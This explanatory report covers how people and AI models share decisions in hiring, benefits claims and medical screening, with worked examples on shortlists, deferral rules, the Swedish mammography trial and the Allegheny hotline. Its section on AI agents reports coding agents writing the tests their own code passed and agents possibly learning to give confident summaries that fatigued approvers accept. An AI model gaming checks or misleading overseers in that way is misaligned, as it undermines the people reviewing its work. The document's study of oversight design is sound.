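P(ranking) = e^(−φd) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the judge's accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that if the two judges are equally accurate and their errors are independent, passing on exactly two candidates always beats either judge alone. Working the formula through for three candidates, with φ at 1 for the ordinary judge and 1.3 for the more accurate one, gives these chances of picking the best:

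| | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Algorithm passes on two, person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Person more accurate | 66.5% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Algorithm more accurate | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |
| Equal accuracy, person fully anchored | 66.5% | 66.5% | 55.2% |

The gain is small even in the favourable case, and it disappears when the algorithm is clearly the better judge. In the last row, the person is fully anchored, so she takes the algorithm's order as the truth and then makes her own errors in following it. She adds no information, and Donahue and colleagues prove that the result is always worse than the algorithm alone. Real recruiters are presumably only partly anchored. In simulations with five candidates, the person and algorithm together could still do better than either alone when the anchoring was weak or the list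 was short. An employer could try to weaken the anchoring by showing the shortlist in random order, without scores.

Two judges who read the same résumé are unlikely to make independent errors. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated an average correlation of 0.43 between screeners' and hiring managers' assessments at the eight companies they studied. The correlation was higher in finance and engineering than in human resources, probably because a résumé shows technical skills more clearly than social ones.

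This agreement also weakens a popular remedy for gender imbalance, which is to put equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. If fewer women apply, the model has to accept women with lower scores to fill their half. A manager whose assessments are similar to the model's will also rate those women lower and drop them, even if she has no bias against women. If her assessments were unrelated to the model's, the group she passed would stay balanced. In simulations based on the companies' records, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the manager's first interview (36% for engineering jobs). Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest training the model to find good candidates the manager would tend to overlook, and in their simulations this raised the share of women with little loss of quality.

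Giving one of the two judges new information also makes them less alike. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,108 applicants who had all completed an interview with an AI system. Some recruiters saw a report on the interview as well as the résumé, and others saw only the résumé. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group of recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates whose recruiters had the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 8.5 points on a difference of 17.5), and two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system. About three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it, so the interview itself also filtered applicants.

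### Sets with a guarantee

Unlike a shortlist of 200, a prediction set contains the right answer with a probability chosen in advance. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed using such sets for tasks where an expert has to pick the one right answer from several. The model narrows the options to a prediction set, and the expert must choose from it. The set is short when the model is confident and longer when it isn't.

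Suppose a job centre sorts CVs by occupation and wants the right occupation in the set at least 80% of the time. It needs some past CVs with known answers. Nine are enough to show the method:

1. Look up the probability that the model gave to the right occupation for each CV. Say these were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get an error score, from 0.05 for the best case to 0.90 for the worst.
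3. Add one to the number of CVs and multiply by the target, rounding up if necessary. Ten times 0.8 is 8, so take the eighth-smallest error score, which is 0.70.
4. For a new CV, keep every occupation with an error score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new CV 0.48 for accountant, 0.34 for auditor and 0.18 for payroll clerk, the member of staff chooses between accountant and auditor. If it gives 0.93 for nurse, nurse is her only option.

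Where α is the share of right answers that the centre is willing to leave out and m is the number of past cases, the guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

With nine CVs, that means between 80% and 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces longer sets, but the new cases must come from the same population as the old ones. The percentage is an average over all the samples of nine that the centre might have drawn. For any one sample, the true figure would typically differ from that average by about 12 percentage points, compared with about one point for a sample of 999 CVs.

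In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort pictures into 16 categories. People who had to choose from the model's set were more accurate than people who could go outside it, even though the first group was certain to be wrong whenever the set lacked the right answer. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), this happened because people who could go outside the set seldom found the right answer when the set lacked it, and more often went wrong when the set contained it.

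This is limited evidence about recruiting. The participants saw only the picture, and without help they were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the model. A recruiter who can call a former employer has a better reason to look outside the set. Hiring also has many acceptable answers. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, adapted the idea to shortlists. Their method makes the list just long enough to include a desired number of qualified candidates on average, and one version does so separately for each group. The method needs data on past applicants whose suitability is known, but employers, like lenders, seldom learn whether the people they turned down were suitable.

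### When the guarantee fails one group

Sets that contain the right answer as often as intended overall can contain it far less often for a minority group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are in group A and 100 are in group B. If the sets contain the right answer for 837 cases in group A and 63 in group B, they contain it for 90% of all cases, but for 93% of group A and only 63% of group B.

The obvious fix is to calibrate each group separately, so that both get 90%. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this fix with 600 people on three tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from short biographies of men and women. The others used photographs and voice recordings. Participants saw no prediction set, an ordinary set or one calibrated by group.

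The group-calibrated sets made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. The odds of a correct answer about a biography improved 1.12 times as much for one gender as for the other with the ordinary sets, and 1.33 times as much with group calibration. For the photographs, the ratio between the age groups that gained most and least rose from 1.26 to 1.51. Including the right answer more often for a group whose cases are harder for the model to classify requires longer sets, which help people less. Some individual effects were not statistically significant, but the direction was the same each time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, later got a similar result on more datasets, with language models standing in for the human participants.

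Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of equal size instead. That makes sense when the options are labels and the person in the photograph loses nothing if a wrong label is left out. On a shortlist, the options are the applicants, and the harm falls on the applicant who is left out. The invented employer would do better to give strong applicants in group B the same chance of reaching the recruiter, even if her list gets longer, and to give her time to read it.

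### Letting people filter first

An employer could also reverse the order, so that recruiters make the first cut and the model ranks or checks the candidates they keep. Donahue and colleagues' analysis applies to any two judges, and in their three-candidate case the second judge's accuracy matters more than the first's. In the table above, the pair finds the best candidate 74.3% of the time if the better judge goes last and 71.4% if that judge goes first. This is a reason to give the model the final choice when it is clearly more accurate.

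Having people filter first is less practical in hiring, because recruiters would have to read all 1,000 applications, which the employer bought the model to avoid. At ten minutes each, that would take 167 hours, compared with 33 for the shortlist. A tired recruiter can also reject strong applicants, and the model can't recover them if it is given only the ones she kept. A more useful check would be to run the model on her rejections and return the highest-scoring ones for a second look. Barcelona's analysts already filter first in a sense, by choosing keywords, but they have no such check.

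### Getting people back

The simplest remedy is a longer list. Suppose the invented employer's next 200 applicants include eight strong ones from group A and six from group B. Adding all 200 to the list raises the best chance a strong applicant can have to 90% in group A and 70% in group B, but takes another 33 hours of reading. A longer list also gives the recruiter more opportunities to choose badly. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were less accurate with larger sets unless the pictures were easy.

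A separate search, as at Jobindex, lets recruiters look for people whom the model ranks low for reasons they can recognize as bad, such as an unusual job title. Searching also takes time, and Jobindex's recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per job. Their choices became more balanced as they went from glancing at CVs to contacting people, and Kaya and Bogers think this is because they paid closer attention. If so, an employer will get much less from a separate search if its recruiters don't have time to use it.

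To estimate how many strong applicants it is losing to the cut, which neither remedy reveals, the employer needs to read a random sample of the rejected, like the benefits agency's sample of unflagged claims. The invented employer rejected 640 people from group A, of whom 16 would have succeeded, and 160 from group B, of whom 12 would have. If it reads 80 applications from each group, which takes 27 hours in total, it should find about two strong applicants in group A's sample and six in group B's. Scaled up, these results suggest that the employer is losing about 16 of the 80 strong applicants in group A and 12 of the 20 in group B. Numbers this small could easily mislead for a single vacancy, so the employer should combine results from many vacancies.

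The case for sampling rejected applicants rests on arithmetic, since none of the studies above tried it. Parasurama and Ipeirotis's records show why it would be useful. They contained hiring managers' verdicts only on people who had passed the first screening, so the researchers had to estimate the others. A model retrained on such records gets no direct evidence about the people it rejects. A sample would provide only a recruiter's or manager's opinion of them, unless the employer also hired a few.

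Comparing pass rates by group takes less work, because it needs no extra reading, but it would have found no problem with the invented employer's model. Overall rates can hide problems in real data too. In Barcelona, men and women reached the shortlist at statistically indistinguishable rates overall, but for mid-salary jobs the women's rate was 0.786 times the men's, just below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

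Such audits also require data on which group each person belongs to. Gender was missing from 24% of Barcelona's records, and Jobindex stopped asking for it in 2021 to keep recruiters from using it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from names. An employer can collect this information for audits and keep it from both the recruiter and the model. The employer also has to keep a record of everyone the filter excluded. If the filter belongs to a vendor, the employer should put that requirement in the contract before the first search.

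## Deciding which cases go to a person

A shortlist gives the recruiter the cases that the model rates highest. Deferral instead gives people the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, and the model decides the rest. To use deferral, the benefits agency would need two score thresholds. It would pay claims below the lower one, refuse claims above the upper one, and send those in between to a caseworker.

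### Chow's rule

In two papers, the first on character recognition by machine (1957) and the second from 1970, C. K. Chow worked out where to set the thresholds. Under his rule, a case goes to a person when the best automatic decision has a higher expected loss than a human decision.

Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs the agency 1,000, counting the harm to the claimant, and a wrongful payment costs 400. A human decision costs 60, of which 20 is the caseworker's time and 40 is the average cost of her own errors. If p is the probability that a claim is ineligible, the expected costs are:

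| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay automatically | 400 × p |
| Refuse automatically | 1,000 × (1 − p) |
| Give the claim to a caseworker | 60 |

Paying automatically costs less than 60 when p is below 60/400, or 0.15. Refusing automatically costs less than 60 when 1 − p is below 60/1,000, or when p is above 0.94. The caseworker reviews the claims with p between 0.15 and 0.94.

The model needs higher confidence to refuse a claim than to pay it, because a wrongful refusal does more harm. Without caseworkers, the agency would do best to refuse claims above 0.71. A claim at that point has an expected cost of 286 whether the model pays or refuses it, so the agency should never defer if a human decision costs more than 286. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the simpler case where both errors cost 1 and a human decision costs c. The thresholds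 are then c and 1 − c, so if c is 0.2, the model decides only when its confidence is above 80%.

To see what the rule saves, suppose the agency's 1,350 flagged claims have the probabilities below. The 8,650 unflagged claims all have probabilities under 0.15, so the agency pays them automatically.

| Probability of being ineligible | Claims | Cost of the best automatic decision, per claim | Cheapest option |
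|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 550 | 40 (pay) | Pay automatically |
| 0.25 | 500 | 100 (pay) | Caseworker |
| 0.50 | 100 | 200 (pay) | Caseworker |
| 0.75 | 100 | 250 (refuse) | Caseworker |
| 0.95 | 100 | 50 (refuse) | Refuse automatically |

The expected cost would be 122,000 if the model decided all 1,350 claims and 81,000 if caseworkers did. Chow's rule lowers the expected cost to 69,000 and sends caseworkers 700 of the claims, which take 233 hours at 20 minutes each.

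The rule also refuses 100 claims that nobody has read, and about five of those claimants are eligible. An agency that wants a person to approve every refusal can send these claims to a caseworker too. The review costs 10 per claim, or 1,000 in total, which equals the cost of one wrongful refusal.

### When there are too few staff

Suppose the caseworkers have time for only 200 claims. The agency can choose which claims to send them by adding a surcharge to the cost of a human decision and raising it until no more than 200 are deferred. A surcharge of 60 raises the cost to 120 and moves the thresholds to 0.30 and 0.88. Caseworkers then get the claims at 0.50 and 0.75, where they save the most.

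The lower threshold has doubled while the upper one has barely moved, because the same surcharge is a larger fraction of a 400 error than of a 1,000 error. The agency therefore handles the shortage mainly by paying more ineligible claims. It now pays the 500 claims at 0.25 without a check, 125 of them wrongly, and the total expected cost rises to 89,000.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, adjust the penalty on deferral automatically during training, raising it whenever the system hands over more cases than the workload limit allows. They also let human performance vary over the day. Their simulated person improves over the first few cases and then gets worse as more arrive, so after that point each deferral makes later ones less useful. The system may therefore send a hard case to the person in the morning but leave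 an equally hard one to the model in the evening. The fatigue curves follow psychological research, but nobody measured them on the people who would work with the system.

### Where the person is likely to go wrong

Chow's rule also assumes that the person is equally good at every case the model hands over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. In their alternative, learning to defer, the system uses past cases to learn where the person and the model each tend to make mistakes.

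The agency would therefore replace the fixed 60 with a figure that varies by claim. Suppose caseworkers often misread the accounts of self-employed people, and their errors on those claims cost 110 on average instead of 40. Adding the 20 for time brings the cost of a human decision to 130. Paying a self-employed person's claim at 0.25 without review costs only 100, so that claim should no longer go to a caseworker, though one at 0.50 still should.

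Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule for the case where all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free:

defer if P(the expert is right | x) ≥ P(the likeliest answer is right | x)

Here x is the information the model has about the case. They also show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add deferral afterwards. Suppose a simple model can't fit both group A and group B, and experts judge group A perfectly. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and does badly on both, but one trained together with the deferral rule can leave group A to the experts and specialise in group B.

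This kind of training needs past cases that record the facts, the expert's decision and the right answer. The agency has plenty of caseworkers' decisions, but it knows the right answer mainly for claims that somebody investigated. Madras and colleagues suggest that the agency doesn't need data on each caseworker, because decisions from many caseworkers may reveal the mistakes they share.

Much of the evidence comes from simulated people. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants and of patients, and trained a second model to stand in for the human. In one test they reversed about 30% of the stand-in's decisions on younger defendants, and the system learned to defer to it less often on those defendants. The best combinations of model and stand-in beat either one alone, even though the stand-in was less accurate overall than the model. However, the stand-in was given information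 about whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of what the model was trying to predict. No judge has that information in advance, so a real organisation shouldn't expect gains of the same size.

More recent work accounts for changes in people's reliability. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system adjusts how much it defers to an expert according to whether her recent decisions were right. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts, it beat systems that ignore time. It can track the expert's accuracy only on cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them because she seems tired, it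 gets no new evidence that she has recovered. Other systems choose among several people. In one test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), three groups of labellers were each reliable on different kinds of picture, and the system learned to send pictures to the more suitable groups.

Learning to defer can also work around a biased reviewer. When Madras and colleagues simulated a strongly biased decision-maker, their system deferred at different rates for the two groups to counteract the bias. At the benefits agency, claimants in group B could be less likely to get a human decision because caseworkers have treated people like them badly. Their outcomes might improve, but the caseworkers would be just as biased on the claims they still received. An agency that discovers such bias should also address it with its staff.

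### The Swedish mammography trial

The best-tested case of allocating people's attention by risk comes from breast screening in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women, which enrolled them between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned half to this usual double reading and half to a procedure supported by AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

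1. The model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images unaided and then looked again with the model's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The model flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

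*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results after follow-up.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
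| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a harder test because they include those the screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers. It did so narrowly, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

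Screening detected 73.8% of known cancers without AI (262 of about 355) and 80.5% with it (338 of about 420). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the roughly 11 fewer that appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that the other group's next screening would catch, and finding those earlier is still useful because early treatment matters. Others might never have caused harm, a possibility that Lång and colleagues had named as a side effect to investigate.

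The trial is strong evidence for this procedure, but it doesn't show that one reader can safely check any model. At least one radiologist was due to read every examination, so the trial didn't test letting the model clear women on its own. It also introduced the allocation, the visible scores and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. An office that copied only the reduction in readers would be using a procedure the trial didn't test.

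The radiologists who read alone were unusually well qualified. All had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 of the 16 in the trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Radiologists can also judge an image without the model's help, whereas a benefits caseworker may see little beyond the model's data.

Even a new version of the same product can change which patients' scans get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian comparison of two versions of a mammography model, found that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Other prospective trials used AI differently, for instance to replace one of two radiologists or to support a single one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in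 Screening Mammography* averages the results of the Swedish trial and two others but advises against using the average, because the trials addressed different questions.

### Errors the model is sure about

A system that defers only when it is unsure never sends its confident mistakes to a person. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran a model on past mammograms that included 1,254 cancers, and 26 of these got the lowest risk score. If a clinic had let the model clear those examinations, no radiologist would have looked at them. But radiologists had found only three of the 26 at screening, so the clinic would have lost those three detections. The other 23 were found later, so radiologists had missed them or could not see them.

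The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases, since it may not recognise that they are unusual. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty will carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer. Designers can address the first problem by specifying some grounds for deferral that don't depend on the model's confidence. For example, the EDPS suggests that a welfare system alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The benefits agency could apply that rule to a claim scored at 0.01 as well as one at 0.50. It would still need to review a random sample of the confident decisions to find errors that no rule anticipates.

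Chow's rule also depends on the probabilities being right. Suppose that 95% of group A's claims with a score of 0.95 are ineligible, but only 80% of group B's. Refusing a group B claim with that score then has an expected cost of 200, not 50, and a caseworker should have decided it. If group B is small, the scores can still look accurate across all claims.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. It describes an alternative that uses the model's measured error rates to find the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. This method has done better than Chow's rule on real data. The agency could test its thresholds on past claims in the same way, separately for each group. It would have to repeat the test when benefit rules or applicants change, because the old thresholds may then send the wrong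 claims to caseworkers.

### How deferral can widen a disparity

Deferral can raise a model's average accuracy on the cases it still decides while lowering its accuracy for one group. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed this for models that decline to answer when they are unsure. It can happen when a model relies on a clue that is right for most people but wrong for a minority. For example, irregular bank deposits might usually indicate undeclared earnings, but in group B they might be gifts from relatives. The model then makes wrong predictions about group B with high confidence, so those claims are not sent to a person.

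Here is how that might look for 1,000 claims:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides everything | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 (14%) |
| Claims it defers | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Errors it would have made on those | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Errors on the claims it still decides | 30 of 600 (5%) | 50 of 150 (33%) | 80 of 750 (11%) |

Deferring a quarter of each group's claims seems fair, and it lowers the model's average error rate on the claims it still decides, but it raises that rate for group B. Even if caseworkers decided every deferred claim correctly, they would prevent only ten of group B's 60 errors, compared with 50 of group A's 80. A claimant in group B would then be almost seven times as likely as one in group A to suffer an error, up from three times before deferral.

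Jones and colleagues found that declining to answer worked better when a model was equally accurate for all groups beforehand. Their remedy, which the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) also describes, is to train the model to do well on whichever group it serves worst, instead of on average. They left open how to do this without much extra information in the training data, and how to account for the delay when one group's cases go to a person more often than another's. Later methods don't automatically solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, train their system to maximise overall accuracy, which can improve while group B's results get worse. An organisation therefore has to compare the model's error rates by group on the claims it decides itself, as well as the share of each group's claims it passes to a person.

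### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as a file system or email. Deferral for an agent means choosing which of its actions need a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends having people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

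At the benefits agency, an agent that prepares claims for a caseworker might work under these limits:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the claimant's file | Little harm | Allow it and keep a log |
| Drafting letters | A caseworker can correct them | Review a batch before sending |
| Stopping a payment | Serious harm, hard to undo | Ask for approval each time |
| Deleting records | Permanent, and never part of the task | Block it in advance |

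Suppose the agent takes 1,200 actions while preparing 30 claims. If it asks the caseworker to approve every action and she spends ten seconds on each, she spends three hours and 20 minutes without examining anything properly. If it asks only before stopping a payment, and this happens three times, she can spend 20 minutes on each request and finish in an hour.

Repeated requests also make people worse at answering them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, describes this as "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A needless request therefore takes up the person's time and makes them less likely to catch a dangerous action later. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training the agent, it can also learn to produce confident summaries that tired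 users will accept.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and the user has to keep track of a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to adapt to, but much of their evidence about agents is users' own accounts, and the evidence doesn't show how many requests a person can handle before their attention fails.

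They recommend several ways to ask for approval less often. The organisation can specify what the agent may do without approval, let software check anything that requires no judgement, and have the agent finish a group of related changes before a person reviews them. Reviewing changes together can also reveal a problem that no single change would. For actions that do need approval, they suggest that the agent might offer alternatives, so that the person has to do more than accept or reject.

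Software developers already work partly this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, divided the work into small pieces, and reviewed the results. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

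Their reviews afterwards relied on shortcuts. Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it, or accepted code because it passed the tests, which the agent had sometimes written itself. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the study provides less evidence about agents that work for hours. Skipping live monitoring is presumably riskier with such agents.

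Limits set in advance work best when software can recognise a dangerous action by its type, such as deleting a record or sending money, and when the harm would be hard to reverse. They also keep working when people are tired. But they must restrict what the agent can access, because written instructions are less reliable. One developer reported that the agent sometimes followed his instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. Advance limits work less well when the danger is in the content of what the agent produces. For example, software can count the letters an agent sends, but a person may have to read one to notice that it threatens the wrong claimant.

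The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval once an agent has proved reliable. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of reliability, because a user who approved everything without checking would produce the same record. Careful checks are better evidence, but even 300 without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. That might be good enough for drafting letters, but if the agent stopped 1,000 payments a year, up to about ten people could still wrongly lose their income.

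## When a person checks each recommendation: what reviewers catch

If a caseworker has to approve every refusal at the invented benefits agency, she receives all 1,350 flagged claims, 950 of them flagged wrongly. Her approval protects claimants only if she can tell those 950 from the other 400. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat this as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of an inaccurate or unfair output among outputs that may be sound.

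Suppose she clears 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, and the agency refuses the rest.

| | Model alone | After her review |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants refused | 950 | 380 |
| Ineligible claimants refused | 400 | 360 |
| Ineligible claimants paid | 100 | 140 |

She prevents 570 wrongful refusals at the price of 40 wrongful payments. The original 100 misses remain.

### Sensitivity and leaning

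Two separate things produce the 60% and the 10%. One is sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a wrong flag from a right one. The other is how much evidence she wants before she overrides the model, which psychologists call response bias. (It has nothing to do with bias against a group.)

Imagine that each file leaves her with an impression of how doubtful the flag is. Wrong flags look more doubtful on average, but the two kinds overlap, and she clears every claim that looks more doubtful than some cutoff. If H is the share of wrong flags she clears and F the share of right ones, the standard formulas are:

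sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. Her sensitivity is therefore 1.53, where 0 would mean she was guessing. Her response bias is about 0.5, and a positive number means she leans towards accepting the model's recommendation.

The first three reviewers below are equally good at telling the flags apart and differ only in where they put the cutoff.

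| Reviewer | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared | Eligible claimants still refused | Ineligible claimants still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant to override | 21% | 1% | about 750 | 396 |
| The caseworker above | 60% | 10% | 380 | 360 |
| No lean either way | 78% | 22% | about 210 | about 310 |
| Clears flags at random | 30% | 30% | 665 | 280 |

If a wrongful refusal costs 1,000 and a wrongful payment costs 400, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the errors left among the flagged claims cost about 750,000 under the reluctant reviewer, 400,000 under the caseworker and 250,000 under the reviewer who leans neither way. Overriding the agency's flags readily reduces the cost because most of them are wrong.

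The last row shows why override rates can mislead. The random reviewer overrides 405 flags, almost twice as many as the reluctant one, without knowing which flags are wrong.

A reviewer may miss a problem, or notice it and let it pass, and an agency that wants better reviews needs to know which is happening. Gaube and colleagues attribute poor detection to badly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. The EDPS warns that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. More training in reading payslips won't help a caseworker who already knows that a flag is wrong but is afraid to say so.

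### Why rare errors are hard to find

The caseworker did well partly because the flagged claims contained so many errors. Suppose the agency now gives her the 8,650 unflagged claims and she reviews them with the same skill, querying 60% of the misses and 10% of the correct payments. She finds 60 of the 100 misses, but she also queries 855 eligible people. Only about one query in 15 is justified, compared with 93% of her overrides when she was clearing flags.

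A reviewer who is wrong 14 times out of 15 will start to doubt herself. If she raises her cutoff until she queries only 1% of correct payments, she bothers 86 eligible people instead of 855, but she finds only 21 of the misses. She can't avoid this trade-off by trying harder, because it comes from the numbers.

The reviewer's sensitivity will probably also decline. Besides the fading vigilance that Bainbridge described, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, point to complacency about highly reliable systems. So a better model is harder to review, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a reviewer will catch the last few mistakes.

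### The Allegheny child-welfare hotline

The best field evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls that allege child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items of administrative data about a family into a score from 1 to 20.

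The score comes from two models. One estimates the chance that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that somebody will call about the child again. The call screener sees the highest result for any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, though the screener can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

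The county later discovered a glitch that had made database queries wrongly return zeros for some of the families' records. Screeners had therefore seen scores that were too low or too high, usually by a little and sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017.

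The staff did use the tool. They went on investigating about 45% of cases, which is roughly what the county could afford, but they chose differently. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. They also departed from it often, and more often when it was wrong:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
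|---|---|
| Any case labelled mandatory | 66% |
| A case that the glitch had wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Any other score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

The investigations supported many of these choices. When staff chose to investigate families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for only 15% of the others.

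Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, a modest difference. Below the top range, they didn't clearly respond to inflated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that the direction of the error also mattered among judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges discounted recommendations that were mistakenly high but tended to follow ones that were mistakenly low for violent offences.

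It's also not entirely clear how the screeners managed this. After the tool was introduced, they investigated about the same share of families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, whatever score the tool displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. That share was higher than before the tool existed, but a displayed score of 5 can't have persuaded anyone to investigate. Perhaps having the tool made staff look harder at the records in general, or something else changed that month, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no change in policy or in the kinds of call.

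The researchers offer several reasons for the good result. The screeners could hear the caller and open the same administrative records that the tool was misreading, so they had access to the correct information. They had also done the job for years without a score. The tool showed only a number, with no explanation that might have tempted them to skip the records. The researchers didn't vary these conditions, so the study can't show which mattered. We also don't know whether people hired after 2016, who never learned the job without a score, would catch as many errors.

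"Correct" here means what the model would have calculated from the right data, which isn't the same as the true risk to a child. Risk is also only one reason to investigate, so some overrides that look like mistakes may have been sound.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in disparities. After the tool came into use, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases with correct scores in the mandatory range, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children, and didn't vary with neighbourhood poverty.

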